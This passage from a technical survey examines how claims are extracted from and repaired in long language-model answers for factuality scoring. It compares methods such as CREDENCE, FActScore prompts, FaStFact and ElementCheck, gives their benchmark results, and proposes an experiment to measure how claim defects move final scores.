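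The paper's tests of individual rewards also only modestly support the checklist. On one set of biographies, the model scored 71.6 after learning from examples alone. Reinforcement learning with both the checklist and the verification reward raised the score to 73.2. The score was 71.7 without the checklist and 69.9 without the verification reward. On FELM, one of the web sets, the untrained model scored higher than every trained version.

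Human ratings measure claim quality more directly. Three of the paper's co-authors rated claims from 25 answers without knowing which method had produced them. The trained model's claims scored well for clarity, faithfulness and completeness. The claims from FActScore's prompt were about as complete, but almost every sentence produced duplicates. A good prompt or training can therefore prevent many duplicates within a sentence, but not repetition across distant paragraphs, because this extractor still handles one sentence at a time.

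### Can a system keep repairing until nothing is wrong?

If a list of claims still has faults after one revision, it can be revised again. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) studies when repeated revision can be trusted to stop and to improve the list. Its system checks whether each claim makes a single assertion, whether the names, dates and numbers in the original sentence all appear somewhere in the list, and whether any two claims have an embedding similarity of at least 0.92.

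Fixed rules first split compound claims, reinsert missing names or numbers, and remove near-duplicates. If faults remain, a language model rewrites the list once. Tran and colleagues prove that, with a perfect grammatical parser, applying the rules repeatedly never increases the number of places where a claim needs splitting, and that the process eventually stops. The deployed system applies the rules only once to save time.

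A language model offers no such guarantee. Asked to repair "The bridge collapsed", it might write "The bridge collapsed and the road was blocked", which adds a second, invented assertion. In one test, about 4% of the model's repairs increased the share of claims with more than one assertion. This is a reason to skip the rewrite when a list already passes the checks, as CREDENCE does.

The results depend heavily on the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed the single-assertion check. Tran and colleagues built the first benchmark by joining and splitting sentences in much the same way as their repair rules do. The second uses sentences that Wikipedia editors split.

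| Extractor and benchmark | No repair | Rules only | Model rewrite only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, own benchmark | 8.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, own benchmark | 13.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, Wikipedia | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

On the Wikipedia sentences, the rules made no measurable difference. The model rewrite helped Qwen slightly and made Phi-3, the smaller of the two, clearly worse. The paper states that one pass of the rules resolved violations in 99.93% of its examples. That is hard to reconcile with these rates unless "resolved" means that another pass would have changed nothing.

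CREDENCE can also create the defect that VeriFact tries to repair. Its grammar check treats an adverbial clause as a second assertion, so it should reject the claim that the Orsel Bridge closes to lorries when the River Velle floods. The rules would then split the closure from the flood, leaving "The Orsel Bridge closes to lorries". The check for names and numbers wouldn't catch this, because both names would still be in the list.

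Tran and colleagues describe a similar case. From the sentence "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline", their system should produce one claim about the crash and another about the website. They note that the claim about the website has lost its time. The cause is also missing, since no claim in the list links the crash to the website going offline. Repeating a repair until the list passes a test can't be relied on to fix problems that the test doesn't detect.

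### Matching the remedy to the defect

The table gives the remedy that seems best for each defect. Most of these choices rest partly on reasoning, because no study compares revision, discarding and prevention with the same model and answers.

| Defect | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent claim whose context is in the answer | Extract from a longer passage, then revise what remains | Moderate: both steps lowered the rate, but GPT-4o did the grading |
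| Ambiguity that the answer itself leaves open | Leave the claim out and report how many were left out | Weak: the effect on rankings is unmeasured |
| Hallucinated claim added to the list | Discard it | Moderate: models detect most of these, but not all |
| Hallucinated claim that replaced a real one | Extract again from the same passage | Reasoning only |
| Duplicate claim | Keep one copy | Moderate: the best matching rule is unclear |
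| Self-duplicated claim | Discard it | Reasoning only: it has no content to verify |
| Missing claim | Add it | Limited: VeriFact's test covers only time, cause and condition |

Merging duplicate claims should come after revision, because revision can make two different claims identical. Checking that each claim follows from the answer should also come after revision, because revision can add something the answer didn't say. VeriFact neither merges duplicates nor runs this check.

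How much revision is worthwhile depends on the extractor. The rough calculation for Qwen implies that it wrongly flags about 23% of sound claims. If 13% of an extractor's claims are dependent, about one in three of Qwen's flags is correct. If a better extractor reduces that share to 3%, only about one in eleven flags is correct, and the rest lead to unnecessary revisions. For a strong extractor, it would be safer to revise a claim only when two judges flag it, or to let a flag trigger a second look at the passage instead of an automatic rewrite.

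## How far do final scores move when the claims change?

Repair is only worth doing if it improves the final scores. Several studies compare scores or verdicts across different claim lists. Most also change the evidence, the verifier or the kinds of statement that count, so better claims can't fully explain the differences.

### The same biographies, split six ways

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* comes closest to changing only the claims. It scored a fixed set of biographies written by 12 models, using the same verifier and the same Wikipedia articles, and varied only the extraction method. The table shows the average FActScore and the scores for four of the models.

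| Extraction method | All 12 models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| FActScore's examples, different instruction | 34.9 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 33.8 | 53.3 | 50.7 | 45.0 | 41.7 |
| WiCE's prompt | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Prompt based on Russell's logical atomism | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
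| PredPatt | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 31.5 |

The averages span 11.2 points, or 2.3 without PredPatt. Changing the instruction while keeping FActScore's examples made a 0.4-point difference, which could be due to chance because the extractor's output was partly random.

The ranking was also fairly stable, with GPT-4 first and ChatGPT second under all five prompts. The largest change came from WiCE's prompt, which turned Alpaca 65B's 3.3-point lead over InstructGPT into a 0.4-point deficit. The cause was probably FActScore's penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims (noted by Huang, DeLucia and colleagues in *MedScore*, 2025) rather than defective claims. WiCE's prompt splits text coarsely and extracted an average of only 11 claims from Alpaca 65B's biographies, so many of the biographies probably incurred the penalty.

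Bad claims can change how models rank. Extracting claims with PredPatt lowered GPT-4's score by 20 points and Alpaca 65B's by 10, which put GPT-4 in third place. Only 83% of the claims PredPatt extracted from GPT-4's biographies followed from their source sentences, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B. Discarding the claims that didn't follow put GPT-4 back ahead of Alpaca 65B by 4.4 points, although the treatment of refusals may explain part of that recovery.

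Adding context moved the score much further than changing the prompt did. In the DnDScore experiments on these biographies, adding context after splitting the text into claims raised the average score by 13 points.

### When does splitting help the verifier?

A change in the score doesn't show whether the old or new score is more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested accuracy on texts with human labels. Their system split each text into claims, searched for evidence for each one, and had a verifier score every claim from 0 to 1. It accepted the text if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5. For comparison, the verifier also judged each text as a whole, using evidence from a single search.

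The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected. Guessing would score 50. WiCE and ClaimDecomp contain short claims from Wikipedia and political fact-checks, while FELM and BingChat contain chatbot answers. AlignScore is the weakest of the three verifiers.

| Verifier | Test set | Not split | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
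|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | WiCE | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| AlignScore | ClaimDecomp | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| AlignScore | FELM | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| AlignScore | BingChat | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| MiniCheck | WiCE | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck | ClaimDecomp | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| MiniCheck | FELM | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| MiniCheck | BingChat | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
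| GPT-4o-mini | ClaimDecomp | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FELM | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BingChat | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

When GPT-4o-mini extracted the claims, FActScore's prompt, which splits most finely, helped AlignScore on all four sets and hurt the two stronger verifiers on all seven of theirs. The pattern was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, where the prompt helped AlignScore on two of four sets and helped the stronger verifiers on three of seven.

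Hu and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off. A short claim is easier to judge than a long text, but every split and every search is another chance for an error. In their model, splitting changes accuracy by

A(claims) × (1 − E) − A(text) × (1 − e).

A(claims) is the verifier's accuracy on short claims, and A(text) is its accuracy on the whole text. The term e is the chance that a single search misleads the verifier, and E is the combined chance of an error from splitting the text and running several searches.

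As an invented example, suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. A weak verifier that judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of short claims correctly improves from 0.57 to 0.68 when it checks short claims instead of whole texts. A strong verifier that judges 85% and 90% correctly drops from 0.81 to 0.77. Repair would help both by lowering E. Hu and colleagues didn't measure E or e.

They also tested whether splitting helps more with longer texts. Splitting the original WiCE claims lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 3 to 9 points, but when they added the preceding sentences to each claim, splitting raised it by up to 1 point. However, they kept the original labels even though the added sentences might contain errors. Adding the sentences also lowered accuracy without splitting from 80.0 to 55.5, which left little room for splitting to lower it further.

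Hu and colleagues' test on BingChat is more convincing. They joined up to nine sentences from an answer and had GPT-4o split the text into a fixed number of claims. For a single sentence, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five sentences, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

Part of the benefit of splitting a text into claims may depend on finding separate evidence for each claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each claim came with matching evidence. Splitting made almost no difference when the evidence for the whole text was repeated for each claim.

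### Errors from splitting, and what happened after revision

Hu and colleagues looked at cases where splitting turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and identified four kinds of error: omitted context, ambiguity, altered meaning and over-decomposition. The first three largely correspond to missing, dependent and hallucinated claims. Over-decomposition covers duplicate claims and simple facts broken into too many pieces.

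In one real case of altered meaning, the extractor silently corrected a false statement. The input said that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The extractor produced four claims, one for each man and institution, saying that he had not founded it. A verifier should accept all four, so the false statement would get a perfect score.

GPT-4o then classified errors across the datasets, and people agreed with it in 83 of 100 sampled cases. FActScore's prompt tended to split too finely, while VeriScore's tended to omit context.

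Finally, Hu and colleagues had a model diagnose the errors in the claim lists and use that diagnosis to revise them. GPT-4o-mini verified the claims throughout. The table again shows balanced accuracy.

| Test set | Extraction prompt | Not split | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | VeriScore | 58.4 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| ClaimDecomp | FActScore | 58.4 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
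| FELM | VeriScore | 65.3 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| FELM | FActScore | 65.3 | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| BingChat | VeriScore | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| BingChat | FActScore | 54.6 | 49.9 | 56.7 |

(The paper gives the unrevised FActScore result on BingChat as both 49.6 and 49.9.)

Revision helped in all six cases, and the revised claims always did better than the unsplit text. This is some of the best evidence that repair improves verdicts. However, four of the gains are 1 point or less, and FELM has only 184 answers, so the small gains could be due to chance.

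The two large gains don't show which repair mattered. The revision prompt covered every kind of error at once and let the model return the original text unsplit, so some of the benefit may come from undoing the split. The new claims also led to new searches, so the evidence changed too.

The harmonic mean probably exaggerates the effect of changing the claims in long answers. FActScore's prompt extracted an average of 58 claims from each BingChat answer. If 57 of them score 1 and the other scores 0.01, the harmonic mean is 0.37 and the system rejects the whole answer, although factual precision would fall by less than 2 points. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 17% of the supported answers, compared with 84% when it judged each answer as a whole.

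Tran and colleagues argue that a verifier judging a compound statement can overlook one false part out of three when the evidence strongly supports the other two. But their own system would also accept that statement, because it takes a majority vote over the parts and two of the three would pass.

### Five metrics and a human score

Wan and colleagues compared five metrics on the 400 answers in FaStFact-Bench, using the same language model in each. The scores in the table are F1@K′, which uses FaStFact's recall formula. ExpertQA's method is FActScore's with Google Search added. FacTool also splits answers and searches for evidence.

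| Method | F1@K′ | Difference from human score | Average error in number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 0.792 | – | – |
| FaStFact | 0.780 | −0.012 | 3.4 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 | 7.3 |
| ExpertQA's method | 0.919 | +0.127 | 21.3 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 | 14.3 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | +0.195 | 9.1 |

FaStFact came closest to the human score, and the other four methods rated the answers as more factual than the annotators did. Errors in the number of claims don't explain these gaps well. ExpertQA's method had by far the largest such error, but its score was closer to the human one than FacTool's or SAFE's.

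The metrics also used different evidence and verification prompts. FaStFact uses whole web pages, while VeriScore, SAFE and FacTool use short search snippets. The human score isn't independent of FaStFact, because the annotators produced it by correcting FaStFact's claims and verdicts. Any mistake they overlooked would bring the two scores closer together. Another table in the paper gives the human score as 0.777, and the two values for the human score differ by more than FaStFact's reported error.

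FaStFact's small average error also hides larger errors that cancel out. The table compares FaStFact's scores with human scores for each source of questions. The last two columns show how often the annotators agreed with FaStFact's verdicts and how many missing claims they added.

| Source of questions | Human score | FaStFact | Difference | Verdicts agreed | Claims added per 100 extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
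| Biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 | +0.155 | 87.5% | 12 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 | 91.8% | 10 |
| LongFact | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 | 93.4% | 14 |
| ExpertQA | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 | 95.6% | 8 |
| HelloBench | 0.889 | 0.774 | −0.115 | 96.0% | 18 |

The average size of these five differences is 0.073, about six times the overall gap. The two largest errors probably have different causes. Agreement on verdicts was lowest for biographies, so the inflated score there is more likely to come from verification than from extraction. HelloBench had the highest agreement but also the most missing claims, so its low score is more likely to come from an incomplete list of claims. Better claims would therefore help more on HelloBench than on biographies.

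### Does keeping sentences whole work better than repair?

If splitting causes so many problems, a metric could avoid it where possible. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, propose a system that does this in four steps:

1. A language model drops uncheckable sentences and replaces pronouns and vague references in the others.
2. It lists the entities in each sentence and links any two that the sentence connects with a checkable fact.
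3. If the links form one compact network, the verifier judges the whole sentence.
4. Otherwise, the verifier judges each linked pair with the full sentence in view. If the evidence doesn't settle some pairs, the system writes new claims about them and searches again.

"Compact" means that the shortest path between any two entities has at most three links. With GPT-4o-mini, about 37% of sentences failed this test or had disconnected parts, and went through the more detailed check.

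Wang and colleagues matched the human-corrected claims in FaStFact-Bench to their source sentences, which gave 5,020 labelled sentences. They then compared ElementCheck with DnDScore and VeriFact on the checkable sentences. The two-way results in the table distinguish supported sentences from all others, as factual precision does. The three-way results also distinguish contradicted sentences from undecided ones.

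| Method | Balanced accuracy, two-way | Balanced accuracy, three-way |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 68.8 | 51.1 |
| DnDScore | 68.7 | 54.1 |
| VeriFact | 69.6 | 51.5 |

Keeping most sentences whole worked about as well as repairing claims. The two-way results are within 1 point of each other, and DnDScore leads the three-way results by about 3 points. Wang and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. In a similar comparison on 2,468 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the two-way difference was about ±2.6 points.

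The second comparison was with VeriScore, which has no separate repair step. On the two-way task, ElementCheck scored 73.8 and VeriScore 74.4, which was not a significant difference. On the three-way task, ElementCheck scored significantly higher, 57.1 against 51.8. It may therefore be better at distinguishing false sentences from undecided ones, but this wouldn't make factual precision more accurate.

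In another test, judging every sentence whole gave a two-way accuracy of 64.7, compared with 71.3 for ElementCheck. The verifier identified 15% of contradicted sentences when it judged them whole, and 25% with ElementCheck. The second search may explain much of the advantage. When Wang and colleagues sent every sentence through the detailed check, adding the rewritten claims and second search raised accuracy from 55.3 to 70.5.

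The dataset may also favour whole sentences. Matching claims to single sentences removed 15% of the original claims, probably including many that drew on several sentences. The test misses some effects of duplicate claims because it merges all the claims from a sentence into one verdict.

Scoring whole sentences also changes what the score means. In the bridge answer, two of the five sentences contain an error, so sentence-level precision is 0.60, even though 8 of the 10 claims are true. The answer gets no credit for naming the designer correctly because the same sentence gives the wrong opening year. Evaluators could reasonably score either sentences or claims, but the two scores aren't directly comparable.

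Wang and colleagues also changed one component at a time. Replacing FaStFact's web pages with search snippets changed its two-way accuracy by 0.7 points. Switching only ElementCheck's verifier from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy by 3.8 points, from 71.3 to 75.1. On this dataset, changing the verifier affected accuracy more than choosing between ElementCheck, DnDScore and VeriFact.

### When the prompt changes what counts

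Medical answers pose a different problem because much of their content is advice, such as to take ibuprofen, or to call a doctor if the pain gets worse. Huang and colleagues designed MedScore to turn such advice into checkable statements without dropping its conditions. The MedScore prompt describes the common defects, gives eight corrected examples and supplies the context of each sentence.

In one example, a single bad split caused several defects. The original answer was that if the tests were rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore's prompt split this into the claims that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon, and that "they" may recommend a specialist. The first two present as fact what was only a condition in the answer. The third omits the condition and leaves unclear who "they" are.

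Huang and colleagues used the same verification procedures for every extraction method. MedScore extracted up to three times as many valid claims as the existing methods. The factuality score varied significantly with the extraction method, and it also varied with the evidence source and the language model.

Part of this variation comes from which claims each method extracts, which can change the score even when no claim is defective. VeriScore extracted far fewer claims than the other methods, partly because its prompt excludes advice. Suppose an answer contains two true background facts and six recommendations, three of them wrong. An extractor that skips advice gives the answer a precision of 2/2, or 1.00, while one that includes it gives 5/8, or 0.63. The lower score is more useful to a patient, who could be harmed by following the wrong advice.

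Repair may improve little where the extractor already works well. *VetScore* (2026) presents a metric for veterinary answers whose extraction step was checked on 120 text segments.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows how much of a score change comes from each defect. That would take an experiment with fixed answers, evidence and verifier, in which researchers repair one defect at a time:

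1. Collect answers from several models, and have people write a correct claim list for each answer and label every claim.
2. Run one extractor on all the answers and mark each dependent, hallucinated, duplicate and missing claim.
3. Make a separate version of the list for each defect, with only that defect repaired, and one version with all of them repaired.
4. Make a control version by rewording sound claims without changing their meaning.
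5. Gather one pool of evidence per answer, and have the same verifier judge every version against it.
6. Compare precision, F1@K with a fixed K, the ranking of the models, and agreement with the human labels.

The control version would show how many verdicts change from rewording alone. Running the verifier twice on the original list would show how many change even when the claims stay the same. A second round with a new search for each claim would measure how missing context affects retrieval, which can't be measured with a fixed pool of evidence.

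FaStFact-Bench has much of the data needed to measure how scores move when claims change. It has answers from four models, about 6,900 human-checked claims, and separate counts of the claims that annotators revised, removed and added. Based on earlier figures, completing dependent claims might change about 3% of all verdicts. If the claims were statistically independent, 6,900 would be enough to measure the resulting shift in precision to within about 0.4 points. Claims from the same answer are related, so the real margin would be wider.

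The benchmark's main drawback is that it contains few defects to repair, because its lists started from FaStFact's fairly clean output. Running SAFE's extractor on the same 400 answers would produce more defects, but people would have to mark them first.
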